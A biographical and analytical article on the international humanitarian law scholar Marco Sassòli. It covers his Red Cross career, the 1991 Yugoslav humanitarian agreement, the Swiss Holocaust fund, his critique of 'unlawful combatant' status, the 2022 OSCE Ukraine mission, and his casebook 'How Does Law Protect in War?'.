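# Marco Sassòli: career and main works in international humanitarian law

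## Legal training and work at the Red Cross, 1985–1997

Marco Sassòli is a Swiss and Italian lawyer who specializes in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how parties may fight a war and protects people who do not, or no longer, take part in the fighting. He worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) from 1985 to 1997. He then became a professor of international law, first in Montreal and from 2004 in Geneva, where colleagues marked his retirement in June 2024. His two main books are the casebook *How Does Law Protect in War?* and a 2019 treatise. He also wrote a 2014 article on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

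The ICRC is a Geneva organisation that visits prisoners, assists victims of war and promotes respect for IHL. By its own account, it had not planned to do field work, but the national Red Cross societies of countries at war asked it to send relief workers because people saw those societies as too close to their own authorities. The ICRC has since worked on both sides of the battlefield, which it can do only if neither side believes it has taken a position on the war.

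The core treaties of IHL are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded and sick on land, the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. The Conventions apply in full to international armed conflicts, which are fought between states. Far fewer treaty rules apply to non-international armed conflicts, which are fought between a state and an armed group (an organised fighting force that does not belong to a state) or between armed groups. The minimum is Common Article 3, which appears in all four Conventions. It forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking, degrading treatment and sentences without a proper trial, and it obliges the parties to care for the wounded. It has no equivalent of the Third Convention's long code on prisoners of war, and a captured rebel, unlike a prisoner of war, may be punished merely for having fought.

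International humanitarian law (IHL) applies even if nobody has declared or recognised a war. In its opinion paper *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?*, the ICRC treats armed conflict as a matter of fact, and regards the lack of a definition in the Geneva Conventions as a deliberate way to keep politics out. IHL is also separate from jus ad bellum, the law on whether a state may use force at all, and binds both sides whoever started the war. Sassòli illustrated this in an interview, Völkerrechtsblog's *Chatting with Marco Sassòli* (2022). Under jus ad bellum, Russia may not attack anything in Ukraine, but if Ukrainian troops are defending every house in Mariupol, Russian attacks on those houses do not breach IHL. If civilians remain, the attackers must still take precautions and obey the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian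 harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

### Basel and the doctorate

The fullest account of Sassòli's early career is a speech by François Bugnion, a friend and former ICRC colleague, which the Fondation Prix Henry Dunant published as *Hommage au professeur Marco Sassòli* (2024). Bugnion gave the speech when presenting him with a prize, so it is a tribute, but its dates are mostly accurate. Bugnion counts twelve years and nine months at the ICRC from January 1985, which is consistent with the years 1985–1997 in the University of Geneva's profile, *Professor Marco Sassòli*. He dates the Geneva chair to 2005, which is off by a year.

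Sassòli took his law degree at Basel under Luzius Wildhaber, who later presided over the European Court of Human Rights, and then qualified for the Swiss bar. The earliest entry in his *Liste des publications* is a 1985 chapter on popular rights in Switzerland, written with Wildhaber and B. Schmid for a book on referendums. According to Bugnion, Sassòli had already worked in the registry of the Swiss Supreme Court when he joined the ICRC. In the interview, Sassòli mentions only a job there after the ICRC, as a *greffier*, an official who in the Swiss system drafts the court's decisions. He may well have worked there twice, but only Bugnion mentions the earlier job.

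After three years at the ICRC, Sassòli asked for a year's unpaid leave to write his doctoral thesis, again under Wildhaber. According to Bugnion, he returned after 365 days with the manuscript. Sassòli remembers the structure as the hardest part. He recalls explaining to Wildhaber at length why every possible structure had drawbacks, and Wildhaber asking him why he didn't write that. The book appeared in German in 1990, at more than 500 pages, as *Bedeutung einer Kodifikation für das allgemeine Völkerrecht* ("The significance of a codification for general international law").

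In it, Sassòli examined an old question in international law, which is how a treaty that writes down the rules on a subject affects states that have not accepted it and so are not bound by it. His test case was the rules protecting civilians against the effects of hostilities in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. He wanted to know how far these rules had changed "general international law", by which he meant customary law (rules that bind states because they accept them as law, without any treaty) and general principles of law. If the rules had become part of general international law, a state that had not ratified the Protocol might still owe civilians the same protection.

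Hans-Peter Gasser's review *Portée de la codification du droit international public général* (1991), published in the ICRC's journal, describes Sassòli's method. Custom traditionally requires consistent practice by states and a belief that the law requires that practice. Sassòli gave most weight to states' approval of a rule and less to their practice in the particular case. He applied what he called a multifactorial analysis. For each rule, he gathered the facts that had helped shape it, such as what delegates declared and how they behaved when decisions came up at the diplomatic conference of 1974–77. He also looked at how states reacted afterwards, in reservations, interpretative declarations or justifications of reprisals. Together, these facts could confirm an existing custom, begin to modify it or, in an extreme case, replace it. He also drew on military manuals and the record of past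 wars, including the Allied bombing of German cities, the atomic bombs and Vietnam.

This approach is risky because states speak more nobly at conferences than they behave at war, so a lawyer who relies on their statements will tend to find more law than one who looks at their conduct. Gasser nonetheless accepted the approach, at least for IHL, because one can verify practice under these rules only in exceptional cases.

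Sassòli examined fourteen rules from Articles 48 to 58 of the Protocol. He found that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants was general law, and that the codification had restored it after the Second World War had put it in doubt. He reached the same view of the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which includes carpet bombing and brought the proportionality rule into written law. The one exception was the ban on methods and means of combat that cannot be directed at a specific target, which he considered new and therefore binding only on the parties to the Protocol. He found no complete prohibition of reprisals in general law, only a common minimum that a state may not attack enemy civilians in reprisal unless the enemy has itself broken the ban on attacking civilians. Overall, in Gasser's summary, the codification strengthened the customary rules protecting civilians.

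### Legal adviser to operations

At the ICRC, Sassòli soon became legal adviser to operations. The adviser answers questions about law and ICRC doctrine as they come up for the people running operations, who must decide what they can ask of a government or an armed group and on what legal basis. Bugnion calls the role strategic because it links humanitarian law to ICRC work in the field.

Between 1985 and 1990, Sassòli published on the status of deserters, the death penalty in IHL, terrorism, and the national information bureau, the office through which a party to a conflict passes on information about the enemy nationals it holds. These topics may reflect the problems he dealt with at work. A 1990 article in a Burkina Faso law review covered IHL in non-international armed conflicts and the ICRC's role in them.

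After the year of leave, Sassòli became coordinator of the four or five lawyers who supported operations, and eventually deputy head of the legal division. Bugnion doesn't date the last promotion, but it probably came after November 1991, when an official document still listed him only as a member of the division.

### The agreement of 27 November 1991

That document came out of the war in Croatia. In the autumn of 1991 the Yugoslav federal government was fighting Croatia, which had proclaimed its independence. Belgrade considered the war a non-international armed conflict, to which only Common Article 3 applied, while Zagreb considered it an international one, to which all four Conventions applied. The two sides were fighting over whether Croatia was a state. Belgrade would have come close to admitting that it was by accepting the full Conventions, and Zagreb would have come close to admitting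 that it was not by settling for Common Article 3. Bugnion compares the situation to British and Continental drivers sharing the same roads, each following their own highway code.

On 5 November, the presidents of the six Yugoslav republics signed *The Hague Statement on Respect of Humanitarian Principles*, in which they undertook to respect IHL and reminded their fighting units of its fundamental principles. The ICRC then invited representatives of the federal government, the federal army, Croatia and Serbia to Geneva for talks on 26 and 27 November. In its notice *Humanitarian meetings on conflict in Yugoslavia* (1991), it presented the talks as giving substance to the Hague declaration. Bugnion recalls that he and Sassòli stopped seeking a compromise on how to classify the conflict and prepared a draft with variants and sub-variants.

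The ICRC's online casebook includes the text as *Yugoslavia/Croatia, Memorandum of Understanding of November 27, 1991*. Under the memorandum, the First Convention governs the treatment of the wounded and sick on land, and the Second governs it at sea. Captured combatants "shall enjoy the treatment provided for by the Third Geneva Convention". Civilians whom the other side detains because of the conflict benefit from the Fourth Convention's rules on internees. For the conduct of hostilities, the parties accepted, among other provisions, Articles 48 to 58 of Additional Protocol I, which Sassòli had examined in his doctorate.

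All of these rules are for international armed conflicts, but the memorandum doesn't call the conflict either international or non-international. Under Clause 14, applying them "shall not affect the legal status of the parties to the conflict". Common Article 3 ends with almost the same sentence, and also encourages the parties to a non-international conflict to bring more of the Conventions into force by special agreement. The Geneva drafters used that method without citing the article, presumably because citing it would have settled the classification in Belgrade's favour. When the ICRC brokered a similar agreement for Bosnia in May 1992, the parties cited Common Article 3.

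Belgrade therefore accepted more than it thought the law required of it, while Zagreb settled for less than it believed the law already gave. *The violations of international humanitarian law against the persons forcibly taken*, a study of the removals from Vukovar's hospital, records that Croatia later became a party to the Conventions by succession, with effect from 8 October 1991. Counting from that date, the full Conventions were in force between two states seven weeks before the signing in Geneva.

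The memorandum had gaps, and the discussion questions printed beneath it in the ICRC casebook focus on them. Some of the sharpest criticism of the agreement therefore comes from Sassòli, who worked on it and co-wrote the casebook.

- Captured combatants got the *treatment* of prisoners of war. Whether they got the *status* is much less clear, and the casebook asks whether Yugoslavia could still sentence Croatian soldiers who had once served in its army for high treason.
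- The memorandum contains no ban on forced displacement. The Fourth Convention has one, in Article 49, but the clauses on civilians pass over that article. This was a serious omission in a war of "ethnic cleansing", and the Bosnian agreement did include a ban.
- It protects detained civilians "in the power of the adverse party". It is hard to say whether that covers a Serb from western Slavonia, in Croatia, whom the Croatian police arrest. To answer yes is to sort people by ethnic origin.
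- The parties promised to ensure that irregular units outside their formal command would comply. The casebook asks whether that provision makes any sense.

Enforcement was weak as well. A party could send allegations to the ICRC, which would pass them on only if they were neither abusive nor public. The accused side would then investigate itself, and the ICRC would not run its own enquiry. The memorandum also left out the Conventions' system of grave breaches, which lists the worst violations and requires states to prosecute them. It may also matter that none of the six signatories was a field commander. Four came from health ministries or the army's medical service, and a fifth was the federal secretary for labour, health and veterans.

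Bugnion says that the agreement legally governed relations between the parties until Belgrade recognised Croatia's independence, but he offers no evidence that it improved soldiers' conduct. He is proud that the ICRC's lawyers for once wrote a treaty instead of interpreting one. The memorandum lists Sassòli among fourteen ICRC participants, and Bugnion, who was also one of the fourteen, credits him with a large part in the drafting.

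The classification of the conflicts remained disputed after the war. In *Lavirint pravne kvalifikacije oružanih sukoba u Hrvatskoj* ("The labyrinth of the legal classification of the armed conflicts in Croatia"), Miloš Hrnjaz still finds little room to question the national narratives about what kind of conflict it was. Sassòli returned to the problem in a 2001 chapter, *The legal qualification of the conflicts in the former Yugoslavia*, whose subtitle raises the possibility of "double standards". He insists that IHL cannot protect victims differently depending on which side of the conflict they are on.

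### Tel Aviv, Amman and Damascus, Sarajevo

Sassòli also wanted to do the field work he had been advising on. Bugnion lists, without dates, eighteen months in Tel Aviv as legal adviser and prison visitor, a year in Amman and Damascus as head of delegation, and ten months in Sarajevo. The official profiles, including the ICRC's page *Marco Sassòli*, confirm the posts in Jordan, Syria and the former Yugoslavia but omit Tel Aviv. If Bugnion's figures are right, Sassòli spent a little over three years in the field and about eight at headquarters.

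During his Middle Eastern postings, Sassòli met members of Palestinian organisations who were detained in Israeli prisons. In Amman, he dealt with the Jordanian authorities and was responsible for the ICRC's contacts with the organisations themselves, chiefly the PLO, Fatah and Hamas. Bugnion traces Sassòli's later thinking about armed groups to this experience. He also credits Sassòli with noticing how absurd it is that many governments, including most Western ones, deny armed groups any legal standing and any benefit from IHL, and then reproach them for behaving like outlaws.

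The publication list supports this only in part. Sassòli's article in the Burkina Faso review shows that he was already writing about non-international conflicts in 1990, quite possibly before he went to Amman. Judging by its title, though, the article concerned the law and the ICRC's role. Titles about armed groups themselves, and how to get them to respect the rules, begin in the 2000s. The prisons and the talks in Amman may have shifted an existing interest in these wars towards the people fighting them.

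In Sarajevo, Sassòli coordinated protection for all of the former Yugoslavia. Protection, in ICRC usage, means visiting detainees, following the treatment of civilians, and raising violations with those responsible. In 2022, he said he had never felt afraid on such trips because even in conflict areas he had faced only the same risks as everyone around him. He left the ICRC in the autumn of 1997.

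## Professor in Montreal and Geneva, and public mandates, from 1997

In the almost four years between leaving the Red Cross and joining a university, Sassòli was secretary-general of a Swiss fund for Holocaust survivors, executive secretary of the International Commission of Jurists (a non-governmental organisation of judges and lawyers), and drafting clerk (*greffier*) at the Swiss Supreme Court. His official biographies don't date these posts, but he probably held them in that order. He was at the fund in the first half of 1998 and had left by September. His publication list includes a 1999 article on globalisation and human rights in the Commission's review, and a 2000 article of news from the Supreme Court in a Bernese lawyers' journal. Two articles are thin evidence, but they fit this order.

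### The Holocaust fund

The Swiss government set up the Fund for Needy Victims of the Holocaust in February 1997, during an international controversy over Switzerland's conduct in the Second World War. Swiss businesses and the National Bank gave it 273 million francs. Rolf Bloch, its president, also led the Swiss Federation of Jewish Communities. Bloch and Sassòli explained the fund's legal design to Jewish lawyers in *The Swiss Special Fund for Holocaust Victims* (1998).

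Bloch and Sassòli insisted that the payments were humanitarian assistance, not reparation. Reparations, they argued, would have to come first from Germany and the other countries directly responsible. Switzerland's share would have to vary with its guilt in each case, so that a refugee whom the Swiss had turned back at the border would receive far more than a survivor who never came near the country. Claimants would also have to prove their losses. Assistance could go equally to everyone in need, on the survivor's own declaration. The payments were about 1,000 dollars each, an amount they thought would insult a wealthy survivor but heat a flat in Latvia or Belarus for two winters.

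This reasoning suited Switzerland because making a gesture did not mean admitting a legal debt. It also spared survivors a search for papers that many had lost. Bloch and Sassòli openly contrasted it with the Swiss banks' earlier demands for standard documentation from survivors and heirs.

Survivors could not apply to the fund themselves, because some 200,000 individual requests would have overwhelmed its secretariat of six. Organisations applied for them instead. The World Jewish Restitution Organization, an umbrella body of nine Jewish organisations, applied for Jewish survivors, for whom the fund reserved 88% of its money. It ran the screening in each country and distributed the payments. It also recommended three of the seven members of the executive that decided on applications, and nine of the eighteen members of the advisory council. Bloch and Sassòli admitted that a court could not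 work like this, but defended the arrangement for a humanitarian and political body because it brought in people who knew the field. They also called the organisation's position a "de facto monopoly" and promised that the fund would monitor it.

The fund started slowly. In September 1997 the members recommended by the restitution organisation stayed away from its meetings, and the others took no final decisions. The first money reached survivors on 18 November, when 80 people in Riga received 400 dollars each. Another 20,000 survivors in Hungary received money early in 1998.

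Sassòli then resigned. Officials of the restitution organisation told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that he left over a dispute about who would decide which survivors qualified. Their organisation had a large stake in that question, and Sassòli's own account is missing. Their explanation is still plausible, because the arrangement he had just described in print left most of the power to decide outside the fund.

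Barbara Ekwall was secretary-general by early September 1998, when she answered a complaint from a Czech Roma committee. The European Roma Rights Centre reported the dispute in *Swiss Fund restricts eligibility for Roma Holocaust survivors* (1998). On 24 August, the fund had decided to help only Roma whom the Nazis had held in camps or similar conditions, a limit it did not place on Jewish survivors. This limit is hard to reconcile with the definition of a Holocaust victim that Bloch and Sassòli had published a few months earlier. Their definition included anyone persecuted for belonging to a group that the persecutors meant to exterminate, and it named "gypsies and Sinti" among such groups.

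By the end of July 2002 the fund had paid about 300 million francs to more than 300,000 people, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland winds up Holocaust fund*. Critics still called it too small, too slow and too inefficient.

### Montreal and the "war on terror"

Sassòli told Völkerrechtsblog that he joined academia only when he discovered that he liked teaching. He was professor of international law at the Université du Québec à Montréal from 2001 to 2003 and has remained an associate professor there.

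Sassòli arrived in 2001, the year of the 11 September attacks. President George W. Bush declared a "war on terror", and in January 2002 the United States began holding prisoners at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. Sassòli responded with a 42-page article in the Canadian Yearbook of International Law on the "war against terrorism" and prisoner-of-war status. In 2003 he wrote a paper on "unlawful combatants" for the American Society of International Law. In 2004 he published articles on the Guantánamo prisoners and on the "use and abuse" of the laws of war.

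Bush had set out the American position in a memorandum of 7 February 2002. He accepted that the Geneva Conventions applied to the war with the Taliban, who had ruled most of Afghanistan, but not to the conflict with al-Qaeda, which was not a state and could not be a party to them. He also rejected applying Common Article 3 to either, arguing that it covered only internal conflicts. He considered Taliban fighters "unlawful combatants", not prisoners of war. The White House explained that they had neither distinguished themselves from civilians nor followed the laws of war. American forces would treat all detainees humanely as a matter of policy, not legal obligation.

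In the tribute published by the Fondation Prix Henry Dunant, Bugnion overstates the US position when he recalls the United States loudly proclaiming that IHL had lapsed. Bush applied the Geneva Conventions to one war, though he interpreted them in a way that gave prisoners little benefit, and did not apply them to the other.

Sassòli objected first to the word "war". IHL applies to particular armed conflicts, and he held that lawyers must classify each one separately. The American attack on Afghanistan in October 2001 began an international armed conflict, because the Taliban's forces fought for the state they controlled, whether or not Washington recognised their government. Fighting against al-Qaeda alone could only be a non-international armed conflict, and only where the group was organised enough and the violence intense enough. Elsewhere, suspected terrorists are a matter for the police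 and the courts, under criminal law and human rights law. This distinction had practical consequences for the six Algerian-born men whom Bosnia handed to American forces in January 2002, because they were not captured near a battlefield.

This matters because war gives a state powers as well as duties. A state at war may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, and may hold captured ones without trial until hostilities end. Sassòli objected that the administration claimed these powers everywhere while refusing the protections that come with them.

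The status of prisoners from the Afghan war then depended on Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention, which lists who is a prisoner of war. It covers members of a party's armed forces, as well as militias and resistance movements that have a responsible commander, wear a recognisable sign, carry their arms openly and respect the laws of war. The Convention states these conditions only for the irregulars, but the American government applied them to the Taliban too, arguing that a regular army meets them by definition. Under Article 5, a captured fighter whose status is in doubt keeps the protection of a prisoner of war until a competent tribunal has decided. The American government replied that there was no doubt, and so held no such hearings for the first prisoners.

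Bush's lawyers then needed a category for people who were not prisoners of war, and they used "unlawful combatant". Sassòli denied that the law had such a third category. In an international armed conflict, he argued, a person in enemy hands is either a combatant, whom the Third Convention protects, or a civilian, whom the Fourth protects. Someone who fights without being entitled to do so is a civilian who has broken the law. The enemy may still attack such a person while he is fighting, may intern him if security requires it, and may try him for having fought, which it may not do to a prisoner of war. Sassòli could therefore say that existing law allowed the United States to deal with dangerous people.

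The American side could reasonably cite *Ex parte Quirin*, the 1942 case of German saboteurs who had landed on American beaches and taken off their uniforms. The Supreme Court distinguished lawful from unlawful combatants in that case, but it did so seven years before the present Conventions. The wording of the Fourth Convention is a more serious difficulty for Sassòli. In some situations it excludes citizens of neutral or allied states that have normal diplomatic relations with the captor, and many Guantánamo prisoners were Saudis, Yemenis or Pakistanis. Many of its detailed rules also concern enemy territory or occupied land, so they may give little protection to a fighter seized at the front. Sassòli's two categories are a sound reading of how the Conventions fit together, but a person in the second category can still have few specific rights.

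In June 2006, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the US Supreme Court held that at least Common Article 3 protected a prisoner taken in the conflict with al-Qaeda. It rejected President Bush's reading of the article and left open whether the rest of the Conventions applied. The ruling moved American law towards Sassòli's position on one point, but it did not address his further question of whether there was an armed conflict in each place where the United States pursued al-Qaeda.

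In the summer of 2003, Sassòli was one of a few outside experts who joined government and academic lawyers from across the Americas at a meeting the ICRC held in Mexico. According to Bugnion, the purpose was to let the US government's advisers hear from their colleagues that no war, whatever its cause, lies outside IHL. In 2006 the US Naval War College published Sassòli's chapter on whether a status of "unlawful combatant" exists. He later returned to the American Society of International Law to compare the Bush and Obama administrations' legal frameworks for fighting terrorists.

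### The Geneva chair

Sassòli became full professor of international law at the University of Geneva in March 2004, according to a conference organiser's *Biographie orateur* (2008). He directed the university's department of public international law and international organisation from 2009 to 2016, according to the university's record. He chaired the board of the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, a postgraduate teaching and research centre, in 2008 and was its director from August 2018 to August 2020.

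Teaching was the part of the job Sassòli liked best. He told Völkerrechtsblog that no other work has such a success rate, because even the students who fail know much more after a course than before it. He liked the growing bureaucracy least, along with fundraising, "because you have to lie to be successful". He taught IHL specialists and also gave the main undergraduate course in public international law to about 300 students, most of whom were Swiss and would never work in a war.

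He also used role play, in which students act as, for example, an ICRC delegate or an army officer and argue the law with someone whose aims differ from theirs. The method suits a subject in which there is usually no judge at hand. The Geneva Academy put role plays on the programme of his retirement celebration and promised presentations on his "original methods" (*Event to Honour Professor Marco Sassòli on the Occasion of his Retirement*, 2024).

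Some of his students later did the kind of work he had done. Zakaria Daboné, from Burkina Faso, earned the highest mark in Sassòli's specialised course, became his assistant and helped him with the undergraduate lectures for five years. Daboné defended a doctoral thesis on armed groups in January 2011, then went home and ran the national commission on IHL and human rights. He also worked on the negotiations that led to the 2019 peace agreement in the Central African Republic, as a member of an African Union mission, and briefed the fourteen armed groups on IHL beforehand.

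One of Sassòli's favourite stories is about travelling to a distant country with two generals for a commission of enquiry. He told the generals that "a professor has his soldiers everywhere" after former students of his met the party at the doors of two different ministries.

He returned to the field once, in 2011, when he spent a sabbatical as legal adviser to the ICRC delegation in Islamabad, Pakistan, according to the biography in the Henry Dunant Prize Foundation's *2024* (2024). The same biography still lists him as director of the Geneva Academy, nearly four years after he had stepped down.

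### Geneva Call and the other mandates

From 2004 to 2013 Sassòli chaired the board of Geneva Call, a non-governmental organisation that tries to persuade armed groups to respect humanitarian rules. Only states can join treaties such as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, so Geneva Call offers armed groups a "deed of commitment" to sign. A group that signs the first deed, on anti-personnel mines, promises never to use, make, stockpile or transfer them, to help clear those already laid, to give its fighters the necessary orders and punish those who disobey, and to let Geneva Call check that it complies. Geneva Call added two more deeds, on the protection of children and on sexual violence, while Sassòli was chair.

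As in the Yugoslav agreement of 1991, a clause leaves the signatories' legal status unchanged, but this has never satisfied every government. Turkey protested when the Kurdish PKK signed the mine ban in 2006, since a ceremony in Geneva can give a group standing regardless of the text. There is also little besides inspection and the risk to its reputation to make a signatory comply. The argument for the deeds is that without them there is usually no promise at all, and that a group is easier to confront with a violation when it has made the promise itself.

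In 2013 he returned to the International Commission of Jurists as a commissioner. Its 60 commissioners are judges, lawyers and academics who are chosen by their peers and support its legal staff. He has sat on its executive committee since 2021, according to the Geneva Academy's profile. The International Commission of Jurists' *The Commission* also lists him as vice-president of the Swiss section and a member of the commission that supervises the Geneva bar.

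Sassòli was also an unpaid special adviser on IHL to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. A University of Geneva profile written after August 2020 listed the post as current. In June 2022 Prosecutor Karim Khan gave the same title to Theodor Meron, a former president of the UN war crimes tribunals (Oxford Law Faculty, *Judge Meron CMG appointed as Special Adviser on International Humanitarian Law*, 2022). Sassòli had probably left the post by then, although a prosecutor may have more than one adviser on a subject.

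### The mission on Ukraine, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within days, 45 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both Russia and Ukraine belong, invoked the Moscow Mechanism, a 1991 procedure that lets a group of members send experts to examine a human rights problem in another member state without its consent. On 15 March the OSCE appointed Sassòli, Wolfgang Benedek, an Austrian, and Veronika Bílková, a Czech, who had three weeks to do the work. In the Geneva Academy's *Professor Marco Sassòli Will Participate in an OSCE Mission* (2022), he said he hoped only for "a first impartial assessment".

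The three experts covered the period up to 1 April. They didn't travel to Ukraine, but worked from public reports, material from non-governmental and international organisations, interviews, and information that Ukraine supplied. Russia declined to cooperate, so they relied on its officials' public statements for its position.

They published their report in April and found clear patterns of IHL violations in how Russian forces fought. They judged that fewer civilians would have died, and fewer homes, schools and hospitals would have been hit, if Russia had respected the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. They considered the attacks on the maternity hospital and the theatre in Mariupol to be war crimes. They also found credible evidence of killings, abductions and disappearances of civilians in areas under Russian control. They thought some of these patterns probably amounted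 to crimes against humanity, but left open whether the invasion as a whole did.

On the Ukrainian side, the experts were most concerned about the treatment of prisoners of war. Ukraine had at first treated captured Russians as criminals and shown them in videos and at press conferences, although the Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners from public curiosity. The experts recorded violations by both sides but considered Russia's much larger in scale and more serious.

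Violations are hard to infer from the amount of damage because an attack's lawfulness depends on what the attacker knew and expected beforehand. Three people reading reports in March 2022 could rarely establish that for a single strike. Sassòli himself had pointed out that Russia could attack defended houses in Mariupol without breaching IHL. The inference is much stronger for a pattern of attacks than for any one ruined building, and the experts used it mainly that way. They also had to stop just as Russian troops were leaving the towns around Kyiv. The killings in Bucha came to light in early April, and the experts could only call for a proper investigation. Bílková and two new colleagues covered events after 1 April in a second mission that summer.

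### Retirement and after

The university, the Geneva Academy and the Henry Dunant Prize Foundation marked Sassòli's retirement on 14 June 2024 with a day of panels and presentations that ended with his farewell lecture. The same day he received the foundation's Field Prize, named after the founder of the Red Cross. The foundation cited his work as an ICRC delegate and his part in humanitarian organisations alongside his teaching and writing. Bugnion told him that all his old ICRC colleagues had thought him born for an academic career, partly because of his voice. He recalled that thirty or forty people put down their pens whenever Sassòli telephoned in the wooden office building they had once shared, which had no soundproofing.

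He is now an honorary professor at Geneva, and in 2025 he was still on the executive committee of the International Commission of Jurists. He had also joined the board of the Henry Dunant Prize Foundation, which gave the same Field Prize to Daboné on 20 November 2025, in the room of Geneva's city hall where states signed the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Its chairman, Roger Durand, delivered the speech, which the foundation published as *Ceremony for the award of the Henry Dunant Prize Terrain* (2025). The initials at the foot of the text, RD-MS-ZD, suggest that Sassòli helped to write it, and he may well be the source of its praise for an "admirably precise and reliable assistant".

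## The casebook "How Does Law Protect in War?", from 1999

The casebook goes back to 1997, Sassòli's last year at the ICRC. In the ICRC's interview *How does law protect in war?*, he recalled that there were already a few excellent textbooks on IHL, but none focused on what governments, armies, armed groups and courts do with the rules in actual wars. The ICRC also wanted an up-to-date teaching tool for its university contacts. Sassòli wrote the book with Antoine Bouvier, and the ICRC published it in 1999.

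Additional Protocol I obliges states to spread knowledge of IHL and to encourage civilians to study it. Universities matter because they educate many of the politicians and officials who will later have to apply the law. Yet few universities taught it, and Yves Sandoz, a member of the ICRC, suspected in his preface that teachers lacked interesting material. In the second edition of *How does law protect in war?*, Sassòli and Bouvier (2006) described their aim as teaching IHL "preventively". They cared less about students learning each rule than seeing the law as relevant and realistic, so that a future minister would at least think of looking it up.

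Teaching from practice is risky because much of the practice is bad. A student who reads about Chechnya, Sierra Leone and Bosnia in one term may well conclude that the law doesn't work. Someone who knows the rules but has given up on them is perhaps more dangerous to war victims than someone who has never heard of them, because cynicism is harder to overcome than ignorance. The casebook's teaching notes, which the ICRC hosts online, therefore advise teachers to explain early how international law can work without a police force, and not to leave enforcement to the last weeks of the course.

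### Editions and authors

| Year | Edition | Authors | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | First English | Sassòli, Bouvier | 1,493 pages, 193 cases |
| 2003 | First French | Sassòli, Bouvier | Two volumes, over 200 cases and documents |
| 2006 | Second English | Sassòli, Bouvier | Two volumes, some 70 new cases and documents |
| 2011 | Third English | Sassòli, Bouvier, Anne Quintin | Three volumes, 2,580 pages |
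| 2012 | Second French | Sassòli, Bouvier, Quintin | Three volumes, 3,030 pages |
| Since 2014 | Online | The same three, later joined by Julia Grignon | Now over 450 case studies and documents |

The book grew longer as new wars broke out. The first French edition was already at the printer's when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, so the authors could only point readers to websites. For the 2006 edition they dropped some cases from before 1949 to concentrate on recent practice. Most of the about 60 additions in 2011 concerned Israel and the occupied territories, Afghanistan and Guantánamo. By then readers were complaining that the book was too heavy to carry, and the ICRC put the whole text on a CD. *New Edition* (2011), the ICRC's notice, lists the three volumes at 70 Swiss francs, the same price as the single volume in the announcement of the first edition, *How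 Does Law Protect in War ?* (1999).

Sassòli lists a partial Serbian translation from 2002 and a Chinese one from 2004, which a political academy of the People's Liberation Army published in Xi'an. The ICRC published the second edition in Russian, Chinese and Arabic between 2008 and 2011.

The online version opened in October 2014. When the ICRC relaunched it in February 2017, it had 14 chapters of law and 325 case studies and documents. According to the ICRC, it now has 15 chapters, more than 450 case studies and documents, an index of over 400 legal terms, and 29 model course outlines.

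The casebook now has four authors. According to Sassòli's publication list, he, Bouvier and Quintin wrote the last printed English edition, and Grignon works with them on the online updates. This explains why ICRC web pages list different authors. The relaunch notice and a page that still advertises the platform list only the first three, while the platform's own description and disclaimer add Grignon, whom the ICRC had earlier introduced as an associate professor at Laval University in Quebec. In 2017 the authors prepared new material with the University of Geneva, the Geneva Academy and a law clinic at Laval. Today they work with the Laval clinic and one at Paris-Panthéon-Assas.

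### Questions without answers

For each topic, such as "military objective", which covers what an army may bomb, the outline of the law gives a short introduction limited to what is important and uncontroversial, followed by references to the treaties, further reading and a list of cases. Each case begins with edited extracts from real sources, such as a judgment, a Security Council resolution, a press release or a newspaper report. A "Discussion" section follows, like the one beneath the Yugoslav agreement of 1991, with questions and references to the relevant articles. Items that the authors class as "documents" rather than "cases" have no questions.

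Court judgments make up a smaller share of the casebook than a law student might expect. The authors thought that relying on them would give a false picture of where IHL comes from, since it develops largely through what states do and accept, and most of that never reaches a judge. They included press reports so that students and future journalists would learn to recognise IHL questions in the daily news.

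Teachers can explain the law first and use cases to illustrate it, or give students a case and let them work back to the rule. To justify using cases, the teaching notes cite the popular claim that people retain 10% of what they read and 90% of what they say and do, but no known study supports these figures. Sassòli and Bouvier made the point better in their introduction, where they say only that people remember more of what they have had to discuss.

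The casebook leaves out the answers to its questions. In the ICRC interview, Sassòli said that in many cases "there is no right or wrong answer". The questions are meant to start a debate under a professor's supervision, by bringing out the controversial points and hinting at possible answers and their consequences. He and Bouvier also wanted students to notice that a solution they like in one case must also hold in another, where their sympathies lie with the other side.

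Sassòli accepted that this can make the book hard for some readers to use, but pointed out that the introductory texts and source extracts can stand alone. That doesn't fully solve the problem, because the book doesn't distinguish questions with settled answers from those that have divided lawyers for decades. Students in a seminar soon learn which is which, but someone working alone may mistake a settled rule for an open one or search for an answer that doesn't exist. Sassòli's 2019 treatise, in which he does take positions, helps with this.

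Sassòli and Bouvier warned that the wording of their questions might reveal a "positivist bias", a tendency to look for the law in what states have agreed or accepted and to keep it separate from morals and politics. They told readers who noticed this bias to rewrite the questions.

### A worked case: NATO in Libya

Eighteen new case studies went online in 2017, according to *What's new on How Does Law Protect in War?* (Niederhauser, 2018). Geneva students wrote them under the supervision of Sassòli and his research assistant Yvette Issar. One of the studies is Alexandra Hansen's *Libya, NATO Intervention 2011*.

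In March 2011 the Security Council authorised states to protect Libyan civilians from the forces of Muammar Gaddafi, who was fighting an uprising. France, Britain and the United States began air strikes on 19 March, and NATO took command on 31 March. Hansen presents extracts from two investigations, both published in March 2012. Amnesty International identified by name 55 civilians killed in the strikes, including 16 children. A UN commission of inquiry examined 20 strikes and found that five had killed a total of 60 civilians. It called the campaign "highly precise" and found that NATO had not deliberately targeted civilians. NATO had described four of the five sites as command posts or places where troops gathered, but the commission saw no sign of this there.

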